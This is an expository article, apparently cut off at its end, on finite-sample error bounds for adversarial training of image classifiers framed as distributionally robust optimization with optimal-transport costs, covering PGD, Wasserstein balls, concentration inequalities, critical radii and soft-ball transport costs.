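# Finite-sample error bounds for adversarial training posed as distributionally robust optimization with transport costs

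## Adversarial training as a worst case over nearby distributions

Adversarial training teaches machine-learning models, especially image classifiers, to classify correctly even when an attacker has slightly altered the input. It fits the model to the most damaging versions of the training data that an attacker could make within set limits. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO), an older and more general idea from operations research and statistics, chooses the decision with the smallest expected loss under the worst probability distribution in a set of plausible ones. Much of adversarial training is a special case of DRO, which lets statisticians ask a question they have long asked about ordinary training: if a model is trained on only n examples, how much worse can it perform than the best available model when both face the same attacker on the whole population from which the examples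 came?

A finite-sample error bound holds at a given sample size n, not only as n goes to infinity. Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, proved such bounds for a wider family of attackers than earlier work covered. Their proof uses optimal transport, the theory of turning one distribution into another at minimum transport cost, and a few standard probability inequalities.

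### Attacking and training

An adversarial example is an input that looks almost the same as a natural one but that the model misclassifies. With images, the usual attacker may change each pixel by a small amount, often 8 steps on a brightness scale of 255. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the defence against such an attacker as a single optimization problem:

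$$\min_\theta \; E_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\|\tilde x-x\|\le\delta} L_\theta(\tilde x,y)\Big].$$

Here θ denotes the model's parameters, x an input, y its label, P the data distribution, and L the loss, which is large when the model does badly. The inner maximization represents the attacker, who may replace x with any x̃ within distance δ, and the outer minimization is the training.

For a neural network nobody can solve either half exactly. The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats

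$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^t+a\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L_\theta(x^t,y)\big).$$

The attacker starts at a point inside the permitted ball and computes how the loss changes with each pixel. It then moves every pixel a step of size a in the direction that raises the loss and applies Π, which returns the result to the ball if it has left. After a few of these steps, the trainer updates θ by ordinary gradient descent, using the perturbed inputs in place of the originals.

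PGD finds a high loss, but not necessarily the highest. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). The final losses for each image were close together, with no outliers. This is decent evidence that gradient-based attacks will not do much better, though it cannot rule out an isolated peak that gradients never lead to. The theorems concern the exact maximum, while every measured robust accuracy comes from a particular attack and may be too high.

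### From altered inputs to altered distributions

The general DRO problem is

$$\inf_\theta\;\sup_{Q\in\mathcal U(P)} E_Q[L_\theta],$$

where the neighbourhood 𝒰(P) is the set of distributions Q from which the adversary may choose. If it holds only P, ordinary training comes back. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey of the field, trace the approach to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who knows the mean and variance of demand and nothing else about it. For adversarial training the neighbourhood has to contain the distributions that result from shifting inputs a little, and for that one needs a distance between distributions that takes account of how far things move.

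Start with a transport cost c(z, z̃), the price of turning the sample z = (x, y) into z̃. It is zero if nothing changes, and it may be infinite. To compare two distributions P and Q one also needs a plan for which part of P goes where. Such a plan is a coupling: a joint distribution π of pairs (z, z̃) in which z on its own follows P and z̃ on its own follows Q. Kuhn and colleagues describe P and Q as two piles of sand and the coupling as the instructions for shovelling one into the shape of the other. The optimal transport cost is the price of the cheapest plan,

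$$C(P,Q)=\inf_{\pi} E_\pi[c(z,\tilde z)].$$

Suppose P puts probability ½ at each of 0 and 1, Q puts probability ½ at each of 0.1 and 1.2, and moving a unit of probability costs the distance moved. Each coupling is determined by the amount t, between 0 and ½, that it moves from 0 to 0.1. The remaining ½ − t at 0 goes to 1.2, while the probability at 1 is split, with ½ − t going to 0.1 and t to 1.2. The total cost is 1.05 − 1.8t. It is highest, at 1.05, when t = 0 and each point goes to its farther target, and it falls to a minimum of 0.15 when t = ½ and each point goes to its nearer one.

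If the cost is the p-th power of a distance, the p-th root of C is the p-Wasserstein distance. In the example, the 1-Wasserstein distance is 0.15. For p = 2, the minimum cost is ½(0.1² + 0.2²) = 0.025, so the distance is √0.025 ≈ 0.158. A 2-Wasserstein ball of radius ϱ ≈ 0.158 is therefore the set of distributions within a budget of r = ϱ² = 0.025. As p grows, the longest move has more influence on the distance. In the limit it alone determines the distance, so the ∞-Wasserstein distance is 0.2.

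This limiting case is standard adversarial training. Let the hard-ball cost be zero if x moves by at most δ and y stays the same, and infinite otherwise. Any finite budget then permits exactly the distributions reachable by moving every input at most δ. The worst expected loss over these distributions equals the expected value of the inner maximum in the formula of Mądry and colleagues. Replacing each input with its most damaging version within δ yields a permitted distribution, so the worst case is at least the expected inner maximum. Conversely, reaching any permitted distribution moves each input at most δ, so the resulting loss cannot exceed the maximum over that input's ball. Kuhn and colleagues give the result for bounded, closed input sets and for losses that do not jump downwards in the limit, and *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) contains an earlier version.

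A p-Wasserstein ball with finite p limits the adversary's average move but not how far it can move any one input. With p = 1 and a radius of 0.1, the adversary may leave 99% of the inputs alone and move the remaining 1% by a distance of 10. This ball contains the ∞-Wasserstein ball of the same radius, so the worst case is at least as bad. Soft-ball costs, which add a finite penalty for leaving the δ-ball, lie between finite-p and ∞-Wasserstein balls.

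### Why reweighting alone is not an attack

There is another common way to measure how far Q is from P, which is to compare the probabilities they give to the same events. An f-divergence takes a convex function f with f(1) = 0 and averages it over the ratio of the two distributions:

$$D_f(Q\|P)=E_P\big[f(dQ/dP)\big],$$

with the value infinity if Q gives positive probability to anything to which P gives none. The choice f(t) = t log t yields the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence.

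Let P_n be the empirical distribution of two training inputs, 0.2 and 0.8, with weight ½ each. If an adversary shifts the weights to 0.9 and 0.1, the KL divergence from P_n is about 0.37. If the adversary instead keeps the weights and moves the first input from 0.2 to 0.201, the divergence is infinite, because P_n has no mass at 0.201. A KL neighbourhood of any finite radius therefore contains only distributions supported on the original training inputs. These distributions can give hard examples more weight, but they cannot include an adversarial example, which is by construction an input that was not in the data.

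Under the more general definition used by Kuhn and colleagues, an f-divergence can stay finite when new inputs appear, provided f grows at most linearly. One example is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. But total variation is the same whether a unit of probability moves a tiny distance or across the whole space, so it doesn't distinguish small perturbations from large ones either. *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2020) also found no strong theoretical link between f-divergence neighbourhoods and adversarial training. f-divergences become useful when combined with transport, as in OT-regularized f-divergences.

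### What n samples can hide

The trainer does not know P, so the trainer replaces it with P_n, which puts weight 1/n on each training sample. The problem with P is the population problem, and the problem with P_n is the empirical problem. Their results can differ even when the adversary is the same.

*Minimax statistical learning with Wasserstein distances* (Lee and Raginsky, 2017) gives a small example in which adversarial training on too few samples can pick the wrong model. Inputs can lie anywhere from 0 to 2, but the population is uniform between 0 and 1. The first model has a loss of 1 everywhere. The second has no loss below 1 and a very large loss, say 200, from 1 upwards. The paper uses a Wasserstein ball, but the arithmetic is simpler with a hard ball of δ = 0.01, where the adversary can move each input by at most 0.01. On the population, the adversary can move the top hundredth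 of the inputs to 1 or above, so the second model has a robust loss of 200 × 0.01 = 2 and the first model is better. With 50 samples, the probability that none lies above 0.99 is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. When that happens, the adversary cannot move any sample to 1, so the second model's empirical robust loss is zero and the trainer picks it. The trainer still picks the wrong model about one time in eight with 500 samples, and less than once in a thousand with 5,000.

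Choosing the model with the lowest loss on a sample favours models that were lucky on that sample, an effect known as overfitting or the "optimizer's curse". Robust training is also sensitive to how the model behaves where there are no data, since an attacked input may land there.

Neural networks can show a large gap between training and test accuracy under attack. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 that fitted the whole training set even under attack. Its test accuracy was 47% under attack and about 87% on unaltered images, so most of the failure to generalize was specific to the robust problem. On MNIST the gap was small. Longer training can also increase robust test error. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that robust test error on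 CIFAR-10 fell to 43.2% and then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while robust training loss kept falling, a pattern they named robust overfitting. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, found the same pattern, mild at a perturbation size of 2/255 and more severe at larger sizes up to 8/255.

Better algorithms cannot always close this gap. Schmidt and colleagues studied two overlapping Gaussian clouds in d dimensions, one per class, in a regime where a single sample is enough to learn an ordinary classifier with 1% error. Any method needs a number of samples that grows like √d, up to constants and a logarithmic factor, to learn a classifier that is robust to perturbations of a fixed size in every coordinate. That rate is specific to this family of distributions and does not carry over to photographs, but the result rules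 out a general theorem that robust learning never needs more data than ordinary learning.

### Concentration inequalities

The tool for relating P_n to P is the concentration inequality, an upper limit on the probability that a quantity computed from random samples lands far from where it should be. In the form that matters here, let G be a collection of functions with values between 0 and β, such as the losses of all models under consideration, and let Φ be the largest amount by which the population average of any of them exceeds its average over the n samples. Then

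$$P^n\big(\Phi\ge a_n+\varepsilon\big)\le \exp\!\Big(-\frac{2n\varepsilon^2}{\beta^2}\Big),$$

where Pⁿ denotes the probability over n independent samples. In words: apart from a known allowance a_n, which depends on how rich G is, an excess of ε or more is exponentially unlikely in n. The allowance is the source of the complexity term in the later bounds, and ε is the deviation term. Three tools produce the inequality.

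The exponential comes from **McDiarmid's inequality**, which applies to any function of n independent samples that changes by at most β/n when one sample changes. The chance that such a function exceeds its mean by ε or more is at most exp(−2nε²/β²). For example, the share of heads in 100 coin tosses meets the condition with β = 1, so the chance of 60 or more heads is at most e⁻², about 13.5%. The true chance is 2.8%, so the bound is loose. Φ also meets the condition, because changing one sample shifts each sample average, and therefore the largest gap, by at most β/n, no matter how many functions G contains.

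That leaves the mean of Φ, which does depend on G. The **covering number** N(u) measures the size of an infinite class. It is the smallest number of functions such that every member of the class lies within u of one of them. Take the functions g(x) = θx for inputs x between 0 and 1 and slopes θ between 0 and 1. Two of these functions differ by at most the difference in their slopes, so at u = 0.1 the five slopes 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 are enough, and in general N(u) is 1/(2u) rounded up. With d free parameters instead of one, the count typically grows like (1/u)ᵈ. Lee and Raginsky define the distance between two functions as their largest difference over all possible inputs, not only the training data, so that it also controls the functions wherever an adversary might move an input.

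**Rademacher complexity** measures how well a class can match pure noise. Attach to each sample a random sign σᵢ, plus or minus one with equal chance, and compute

$$\mathcal R_n(G)=E\Big[\sup_{g\in G}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,g(z_i)\Big].$$

A single fixed function has Rademacher complexity zero, because the signs cancel on average. A class that can take the values 0 and 1 in any pattern on the samples has complexity ½ however many samples there are, because for every draw of signs it has a member equal to 1 exactly where the sign is positive. The functions θx have complexity at most 1/(2√n), because the best slope is 1 if the signed average of the inputs is positive and 0 if not, and that average is typically no larger than 1/√n. By a standard theorem, the mean of Φ is at most twice the Rademacher complexity, so a_n can be 2𝓡ₙ(G).

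For a neural network nobody can work out the best match to noise by hand. Dudley's entropy integral gets around this by bounding the Rademacher complexity through covering numbers at all scales at once. In the form that Birrell and Shen use,

$$\mathcal R_n(G)\le\frac{12}{\sqrt n}\int_0^\beta\sqrt{\log N(u)}\,du.$$

For the functions θx, the integral is about 0.54, so the bound is 6.4/√n, about thirteen times the 0.5/√n from the direct calculation. At n = 50,000, the bound is 0.029 and the direct calculation gives 0.0022. The bound has the right rate in n, but its constant is larger than necessary. This doesn't affect a proof of convergence, though it matters a good deal for a numerical estimate of the error.

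The deviation term is easier to evaluate. Take a loss between 0 and 1, so that β = 1, and n = 50,000, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set. For 95% confidence set exp(−2nε²) = 0.05 and solve:

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2\cdot 50{,}000}}\approx 0.0055.$$

This covers errors in one direction. Splitting the 5% between both directions raises the deviation term to 0.0061, and 99.9% confidence in one direction raises it to 0.0083. Extra confidence therefore takes relatively few additional samples, but halving ε requires quadrupling n. The term also grows in proportion to β, so a loss that can reach 10 has a deviation term of 0.055 at the same n and 95% confidence in one direction.

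## Deciding what the guarantee should say

People use the term "generalization bound" for three different statements about robust training, and a proof of one does not automatically prove the others. To state them, fix a budget r and write

$$F_r(\theta)=\sup_{Q:\,C(P,Q)\le r}E_Q[L_\theta],\qquad F_{n,r}(\theta)=\sup_{Q:\,C(P_n,Q)\le r}E_Q[L_\theta]$$

for the robust loss of a model θ on the population and on the training sample. The trained model θₙ is the one that minimizes the empirical robust loss F_{n,r}.

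| Guarantee | What holds with high probability | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Value | $\inf_\theta F_{n,r}(\theta)$ is close to $\inf_\theta F_r(\theta)$ | Is the final training loss a fair estimate of the best robust loss available on the population? |
| Excess risk | $F_r(\theta_n)-\inf_\theta F_r(\theta)$ is small | Would another model in the class have withstood the same attacker much better? |
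| Upper bound | $E_P[L_\theta]\le F_{n,r}(\theta)$ for every θ | Will the loss on new, unattacked data stay below a number computed from the training data? |

The optimal robust losses on the sample and the population can be close while the excess robust risk is large, and the reverse can also happen. Suppose model A has a population robust loss of 0.50 and model B has one of 0.90, while their robust losses on the sample are 0.50 and 0.49. The trainer picks B, so the excess robust risk is 0.40, although the two optimal values differ by only 0.01. If the sample losses are instead 0.20 for A and 0.60 for B, the trainer picks A and the excess risk is zero, but the training loss understates the best achievable population loss by 0.30. An upper bound is easy to get by enlarging the transport ball. With a large enough budget, every model's robust loss equals the highest loss it can have anywhere,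 which is a valid upper bound but contains no information about P.

Most proofs establish the value and excess-risk guarantees together. If the empirical robust loss is within e of the population robust loss for every model in the class, then the optimal values differ by at most e. The excess risk is at most 2e, because the trained model's empirical loss is at most e below its population loss, and the best model's is at most e above.

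### A fixed attacker or a shrinking ball

In adversarial training, the size of the neighbourhood describes the attacker, such as one who may change each pixel by up to 8/255, so it must stay fixed as the sample size n grows. The target is the population problem with that same size, which calls for a value guarantee or an excess-risk guarantee. An upper bound on the ordinary loss would be valid but loose. The CIFAR-10 network of Schmidt and colleagues made about four times as many errors under attack as without one, so even knowing its robust error exactly would leave its ordinary error very uncertain.

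Much of operations research involves no attacker, so the ball only has to account for sampling error, the difference between Pₙ and P. This error shrinks as n grows, so the ball should shrink too. Otherwise the decision will be more cautious than it needs to be. For example, take a 1-Wasserstein ball of radius 0.1 and a loss whose steepest slope is 2 and which keeps rising at that slope far away. The worst-case average loss over the ball is then 0.2 higher than the average loss under Pₙ at every sample size.

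In *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015) proved that the optimal robust value converges to the optimal ordinary value when the radius shrinks suitably. This convergence requires some regularity. For example, if the whole population sits at 0 and the loss is 0 there but 1 at every point above 0, the robust loss is 1 for every positive radius. This limit would be wrong for adversarial training anyway, because the attacker disappears as the radius shrinks to zero.

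Birrell and Shen group earlier Wasserstein bounds by whether they require a fixed radius, require a shrinking one, or allow either, and they place adversarial training in the fixed-radius group. They also argue that, for adversarial training, showing that the empirical problem converges to the population problem is more meaningful than showing only that the empirical problem gives an upper bound on the population problem.

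### Making the ball large enough to contain P

The original route to an upper bound is short. It starts from a theorem of Nicolas Fournier and Arnaud Guillin on how far a sample lies from its source. If the data have d dimensions (d ≠ 2) and the distribution has light tails, as any bounded distribution does, then for radii ϱ up to 1

$$P^n\big(W_1(P,P_n)\ge\varrho\big)\le c_1\exp\!\big(-c_2\,n\,\varrho^{\max\{d,2\}}\big),$$

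where W₁ is the 1-Wasserstein distance and the constants c₁ and c₂ depend on the dimension and the tails. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn set the right-hand side equal to an acceptable failure probability η and solve for the radius, which for large enough n gives

$$\varrho_n=\left(\frac{\log(c_1/\eta)}{c_2\,n}\right)^{1/\max\{d,2\}}.$$

With probability at least 1 − η, the ball of this radius around Pₙ contains P. The adversary can then choose P, so the worst expected loss over the ball is at least the expected loss under P. This bound holds for every model at once and has no complexity term, so the class of models can be arbitrarily rich.

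Containment can also limit the ordinary excess risk, as Zeng and Lam (2022) showed in *Generalization Bounds with Minimal Dependency on Hypothesis Class via Distributionally Robust Optimization*. Let θ* be the model with the lowest ordinary population loss. If the ball contains P, the trained model's ordinary loss is at most its worst-case loss over the ball, which is at most that of θ* because training minimizes the worst-case loss. The excess risk is therefore at most the gap between the worst-case and ordinary losses of θ*, and this bound does not depend on the other models in the class. For a 1-Wasserstein ball of radius ϱ and a loss of θ* with slope at most s, the gap is at most 2ϱs, since every distribution in the ball lies within 2ϱ of P.

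The weakness of this approach is the exponent 1/d, which makes the bound shrink very slowly with n when d is large, a problem known as the curse of dimensionality. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, so with n = 50,000 images the factor n^(−1/d) is about 0.9965, compared with 1 for a single image. Reducing it to one half would take 2³⁰⁷² images, a number with 925 digits. The constants multiply the factor but do not change how it depends on n.

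A Wasserstein ball around Pₙ can need a large radius to contain P, however careful the proof. Turning Pₙ into P means moving probability from the training inputs to everywhere that P puts it, so the 1-Wasserstein distance between them is at least the average distance from a fresh input to the nearest training input. Suppose inputs were uniform on the 3,072-dimensional unit cube and distance meant the largest change in any coordinate. The chance that a fresh input lies within 0.49 of a given training input is at most 0.98³⁰⁷², so the chance that it lies that close to any of 50,000 training inputs is below 10⁻²². Practically every fresh input is therefore more than 0.49 from all of the training data, and a ball that contains P would need a radius more than fifteen times the usual attack size of 8/255. The real distance is smaller because photographs are nothing like uniform noise.

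Containment also fails under the costs used in adversarial training, because they don't allow labels to change. If 10% of the population are cats but 10.1% of the sample are, no permitted transport plan connects the two distributions, so the transport cost between them is infinite for every δ.

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn describe their radius as over-conservative. The constants make the ball larger than it needs to be, and the formula does not depend on the particular training data. The robust loss may also lie above the ordinary loss when P is outside the ball, so a guarantee can avoid the curse of dimensionality by not requiring the ball to contain P.

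### Reaching one over root n

The 1-Wasserstein distance between P and Pₙ equals the largest gap between population and sample averages over all functions with slope at most 1. One of these functions is the distance to the nearest training input, which is zero at every training input and large almost everywhere else. If a ball around Pₙ contains P, its radius bounds the gap for this function too, although nobody would use the function as a loss. For any function fixed in advance, the gap is only of order 1/√n.

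Jose Blanchet and colleagues had already used this to weaken the requirement that the ball contain P. They required only that it contain some distribution under which a solution that is optimal for P is also optimal. This permits a radius of order 1/√n, but the general result holds only in the limit of large n with the dimension fixed. Gao (2020) obtained this rate at finite n in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*.

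Gao's argument is easiest to follow for p = 1. Suppose P satisfies a transportation-information inequality, meaning that for some constant τ and every distribution Q

$$W_1(Q,P)\le\sqrt{\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)}.$$

Any distribution on a set of diameter D satisfies this condition with τ = 2D². With probability at least 1 − e^(−t), the sample average of a loss with slope at most s then falls short of its population average by no more than s√(τt/n). Taking the worst case over a Wasserstein ball of radius ϱ raises the sample average by ϱs, so choosing ϱ = √(τt/n) covers the shortfall. For a single loss, D = 1, n = 50,000 and 95% confidence, the radius is about 0.011.

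To cover all models at once, Gao applies this to a finite grid of parameters and adds a remainder of order 1/n (for p = 1) to account for the gaps between grid points. The radius depends on the logarithm of the number of grid points, so with k parameters it is of order √(k/n), up to a logarithmic factor. The important improvement is that the exponent no longer depends on the dimension of the data, but for a network with ten million parameters and 50,000 samples, √(k/n) is about 14. A second argument, which uses the Rademacher complexity of only those losses that vary little, removes the dependence on dimension in some of Gao's examples.

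The assumptions are also more restrictive than they look. The claim that the ball adds the full ϱs requires an unbounded input space and a loss that keeps rising at its steepest slope arbitrarily far away, which rules out any bounded, non-constant loss. Gao gives an example in which the rate still holds without this condition. For p = 2, the loss needs a gradient that changes smoothly, and P must satisfy a stronger inequality.

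Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick (2023), in *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models*, removed the remainder, so that the robust loss is an exact upper bound. Their proof turns sampling error into lost budget. It uses the fact that the robust loss can also be computed by putting a price λ on the budget:

$$F_{n,r}(\theta)=\inf_{\lambda\ge0}\{\lambda r+E_{P_n}[L_\theta^\lambda]\},\qquad L_\theta^\lambda(z)=\sup_{\tilde z}\{L_\theta(\tilde z)-\lambda c(z,\tilde z)\}.$$

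Suppose that the best price is at least some λ_low > 0 for every model. Suppose also that, for all prices from λ_low upwards, replacing Pₙ by P raises the expectation by no more than λa. Then the expression in braces is at least λ(r − a) + E_P[L_θ^λ], and taking the infimum gives

$$F_{n,r}(\theta)\ge F_{r-a}(\theta)\ge E_P[L_\theta]\qquad\text{whenever } r\ge a.$$

The empirical robust loss thus bounds the population robust loss with a slightly smaller budget, and therefore also the ordinary population loss. The budget shrinks by an amount a of order 1/(λ_low√n), where λ_low is a lower bound on the dual multiplier. Azizian and colleagues use half the squared Euclidean distance as the transport cost and show that the multiplier is then at least of order 1/ϱ, so a is of order ϱ/√n. Since the full budget is ϱ², a radius ϱ of order 1/√n is enough to cover this reduction.

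The bound is also useful against a real attacker because it passes through a population robust loss. Let ϱₙ be the smallest admissible radius, up to constants. Training with radius ϱ covers every distribution whose squared distance from P is at most ϱ(ϱ − ϱₙ). A training radius of about s + ϱₙ/2 therefore gives an upper bound on the loss under all shifts of size up to s. Only this form of the upper-bound guarantee suits adversarial training, though it assumes a limit on the average squared movement of the inputs rather than on the movement of each one.

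The exact guarantee requires more conditions. The inputs must lie in a bounded, closed and convex set, and P must place no probability near the set's edge. The losses must be twice differentiable, with bounded and smoothly varying derivatives, and their average squared gradient must stay above a positive constant over the class. A further condition controls how the losses decrease away from their maxima; without it, the theorem still holds, but only up to an unspecified maximum radius. Logistic and linear regression qualify if the parameters stay away from zero. Networks with smooth activation functions meet the differentiability requirement, but those with the common ReLU activation do not, because ReLU has a kink at zero.

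*Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* (Le and Malick, 2024) drops the differentiability assumption. It requires a compact sample space, a continuous cost that is zero only between identical points, and a compact class of continuous losses whose entropy integral is finite. ReLU networks with bounded parameters meet these conditions. The theorem gives the upper bound for any budget above α/√n, once n is large enough.

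Le and Malick's ρ is a budget on the transport cost, not a radius. The two are the same when p = 1, but with squared distance a budget of order n^(−1/2) corresponds to a radius of order n^(−1/4). At n = 50,000, n^(−1/2) is 0.0045 and n^(−1/4) is 0.067. Le and Malick's theorem is more general than that of Azizian and colleagues but weaker where both apply, because it uses a constant lower bound on the dual multiplier instead of one that grows as the ball shrinks.

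The constants are large as well. If the maximum loss, the entropy integral, λ_low and the critical radius (explained below) are all 1, then α is about 293 at 95% confidence. The smallest admissible budget at n = 50,000 is then 1.3, and the theorem needs about 2.6 million samples before it applies. For logistic regression, Le and Malick's estimate of λ_low shrinks exponentially as the data or the parameters get larger, which makes α larger still. Le and Malick name the constants as a limitation. The theorem establishes a rate, but its constants are too large for it to be used to choose a radius.

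### The critical radius

The proofs divide by the price λ, so they break down if the price can fall to zero. That happens when extra budget is worthless to the adversary because every input already sits where the loss is highest. Le and Malick define the critical radius, again in units of cost, as

$$\rho_{\text{crit}}=\inf_\theta E_{z\sim P}\big[\min\{c(z,\tilde z):\tilde z\text{ maximizes }L_\theta\}\big].$$

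ρ_crit is the smallest average cost, over all models in the class, of moving the population to a point where the model's loss is at its maximum. For example, suppose inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and the cost is the distance moved. If the loss is x, its maximum is at 1, and the average distance to 1 is ½. If the class also contains a loss that peaks at ½, the average distance to that peak is ¼, so ρ_crit is at most ¼.

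At or beyond the critical radius, at least one model in the class has a population robust loss equal to its maximum loss, whatever P is and however large the budget becomes. Once the budget exceeds the critical radius by α/√n, the same is true of the empirical robust loss with high probability. The upper bound remains valid, since a larger budget can only raise the robust loss, but it is vacuous for such a model. A budget for sampling error therefore has to lie between a lower limit that falls with n and an upper limit that does not. Azizian and colleagues' upper limit is close to half their critical radius, which they measure as a distance. Le and Malick's two-sided control of the robust loss holds only up to about a quarter of their own critical radius.

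### Who first went beyond Wasserstein costs?

Birrell and Shen write that, to their knowledge, no earlier work shows convergence of the empirical problem to the population problem for transport costs outside the p-Wasserstein family. Le and Malick's results contradict this as worded. Besides the lower limit on the empirical robust loss they prove an upper one, which they call an excess bound. (It limits how far the empirical robust loss can overshoot, and is not a bound on excess robust risk.) For fixed budgets below about ρ_crit/4 and large n, the two together give, for every model and with high probability,

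$$F_{r-a}(\theta)\le F_{n,r}(\theta)\le F_{r+a}(\theta),\qquad a=\alpha/\sqrt n .$$

Azizian and colleagues had stated such a two-sided bound for squared Euclidean distance and noted that both sides converge to the same limit. The two sides also converge to the same limit for Le and Malick's general costs. As a function of the budget, the robust loss is an infimum of straight lines, so it is concave. If losses lie between 0 and β, its slope at r is at most β/r, so changing the budget by an amount a changes the robust loss by at most aβ/(r − a). The empirical robust loss is then uniformly close to the population robust loss. This gives both the value guarantee and the excess-risk guarantee at a rate of 1/√n for fixed r.

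Le and Malick's theorem does not cover the hard-ball or soft-ball costs of adversarial training. It requires the cost to be finite, continuous and positive between any two different points. A hard-ball cost is infinite beyond δ and zero for every movement within it, so it violates all three conditions. A soft-ball cost is finite for movements of the input but still zero throughout the δ-ball. Both also assign infinite cost to changing the label, whereas Le and Malick's classification example assigns a finite cost κ, so an adversary with budget r can flip a fraction r/κ of the labels. Their proof might extend to some soft balls, but Birrell and Shen's theorem already covers soft balls and has no critical radius.

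### Tuning and learning the radius

For sampling error, the theory gives the right power of n but no usable number. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn advised choosing the radius by bootstrap or cross-validation, and this is still common. *Learning Distributionally Robust First-Order Methods for Convex Optimization* (2026), on learned optimization algorithms, certifies a radius that falls only as N^(−1/q) in the number N of training problems, where q can be very large. Its experiments use a cross-validated radius instead, so the certificate applies to a different ball.

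Conformal prediction offers another way to set the scale of the radius. It uses held-out data to find a threshold that a new observation will exceed with at most a chosen probability, by taking a slightly higher quantile than the nominal one. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) suggests a radius derived from this correction as a starting point. Controlling one quantile doesn't ensure that P lies in the ball, so this radius is not certified.

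Other recent work uses data to determine the whole neighbourhood. In *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, Guo (2026) uses one model to predict the centre, in place of Pₙ, and another to predict the radius, which a conformal step then corrects. The containment argument still works because it requires only that the ball contain P with the desired probability, wherever its centre is. In tests on inventory problems and on synthetic and real portfolios, calibration could make the sets more reliable, but it did not consistently produce smaller radii or better decisions. *Distributionally Robust Control with End-to-End Statistically Guaranteed Metric Learning* (2025) learns the shape of the neighbourhood from the performance of the resulting controller, and its method outperformed conventional Wasserstein control on numerical and inventory tasks.

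In *Local-Discrepancy Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Papagoudis and Boskos (2026) split the input space into regions and give each its own transport budget. With a single budget, the adversary can use little of it in one region and the rest in another, which produces distributions under which the observed data would be very unlikely. They set the budgets by simulation, so that the neighbourhood contains the true distribution at a target rate over a given family of distributions, and leave an analytical finite-sample guarantee to later work.

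None of these methods can choose δ for adversarial training. Cross-validation on unattacked data would select the δ with the lowest ordinary loss, and that δ may well be zero.

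## Choosing the transport cost and writing the dual problem

To train against an attacker, one first has to express what the attacker can do as a transport cost. The usual costs in adversarial training have the form

$$c\big((x,y),(\tilde x,\tilde y)\big)=\begin{cases}\varphi(\|\tilde x-x\|)&\text{if }\tilde y=y,\\ \infty&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The transport cost is a function φ of the distance an input moves, and it is infinite if the label changes. The distance may be Euclidean or, for images, the largest change in any pixel, and φ remains to be chosen.

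### Powers, hard balls and soft balls

With a power cost, φ(t) = tᵖ, the neighbourhood is a p-Wasserstein ball. Every movement the adversary makes, however small, has a positive cost, so there is no zero-cost distance δ. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, trained networks with the squared Euclidean distance as the cost. *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) uses a 2-Wasserstein ball to fine-tune networks that already withstand attacks that perturb each input within a separate limit.

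The hard-ball cost has φ(t) = 0 up to δ and φ(t) = ∞ beyond it. Every permitted plan has zero transport cost, so the size of the neighbourhood depends only on δ, not on r. This cost underlies PGD training, the method of Mądry and colleagues, and two later methods, TRADES and MART, whose losses also use the unaltered input.

Under a soft-ball cost, the adversary can still move an input by up to δ without penalty, but moving it a distance t > δ incurs a finite penalty ψ(t − δ). Both δ and r now matter, because r limits the average penalty. Suppose δ = 0.1, ψ(t) = t² and r = 0.0025. The adversary can move every input by 0.15, because an excess of 0.05 incurs a penalty of 0.05² = 0.0025. It can also move 99% of the inputs by 0.1 and the remaining 1% by 0.6, because the average penalty is again 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025. A finite penalty therefore sets no strict limit on how far any single input can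 move. Doubling both ψ and r leaves the neighbourhood unchanged, so r can be interpreted only when ψ is known.

Birrell and Shen work out three such penalties, which differ most at the edge of the ball and far outside it.

- A power, ψ(t) = atᵠ with q > 1, is almost free at first. With a = 1 and q = 2, an excess of 0.01 costs 0.0001. If the loss is still rising steadily at the edge of the ball, the adversary gains by stepping slightly outside it, however high the price λ of the budget.
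- A power plus a linear term, ψ(t) = atᵠ + bt, costs at least b per unit of excess. If the loss rises by at most s per unit of distance, leaving the ball never pays once λ reaches s/b.
- An exponential, ψ(t) = a(e^(qt) − 1), has a similar threshold at s/(aq) and makes long moves extremely expensive. With a = 0.01 and q = 100, an excess of 0.01 costs 0.017, an excess of 0.05 costs 1.5, and an excess of 0.1 costs 220.

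The idea of softening the ball for adversarial training in this way comes from Bui, Le and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training*, who reported that it improved robust accuracy. Their cost is slightly different:

$$\varphi(t)=\begin{cases}t&\text{if }t<\delta,\\ \delta+(t-\delta)/\tau&\text{if }t\ge\delta.\end{cases}$$

The temperature τ sets how steeply the transport cost rises outside the ball. Movement inside the ball also has a cost, and the ball's size and the budget are set equal, so r = δ. As τ shrinks to zero, leaving the ball becomes impossible and the problem turns into PGD training. No input can then move farther than δ, so the average distance cannot exceed the budget. With a budget below δ, this equivalence could fail, because moving every input to the edge of the ball would exceed the budget.

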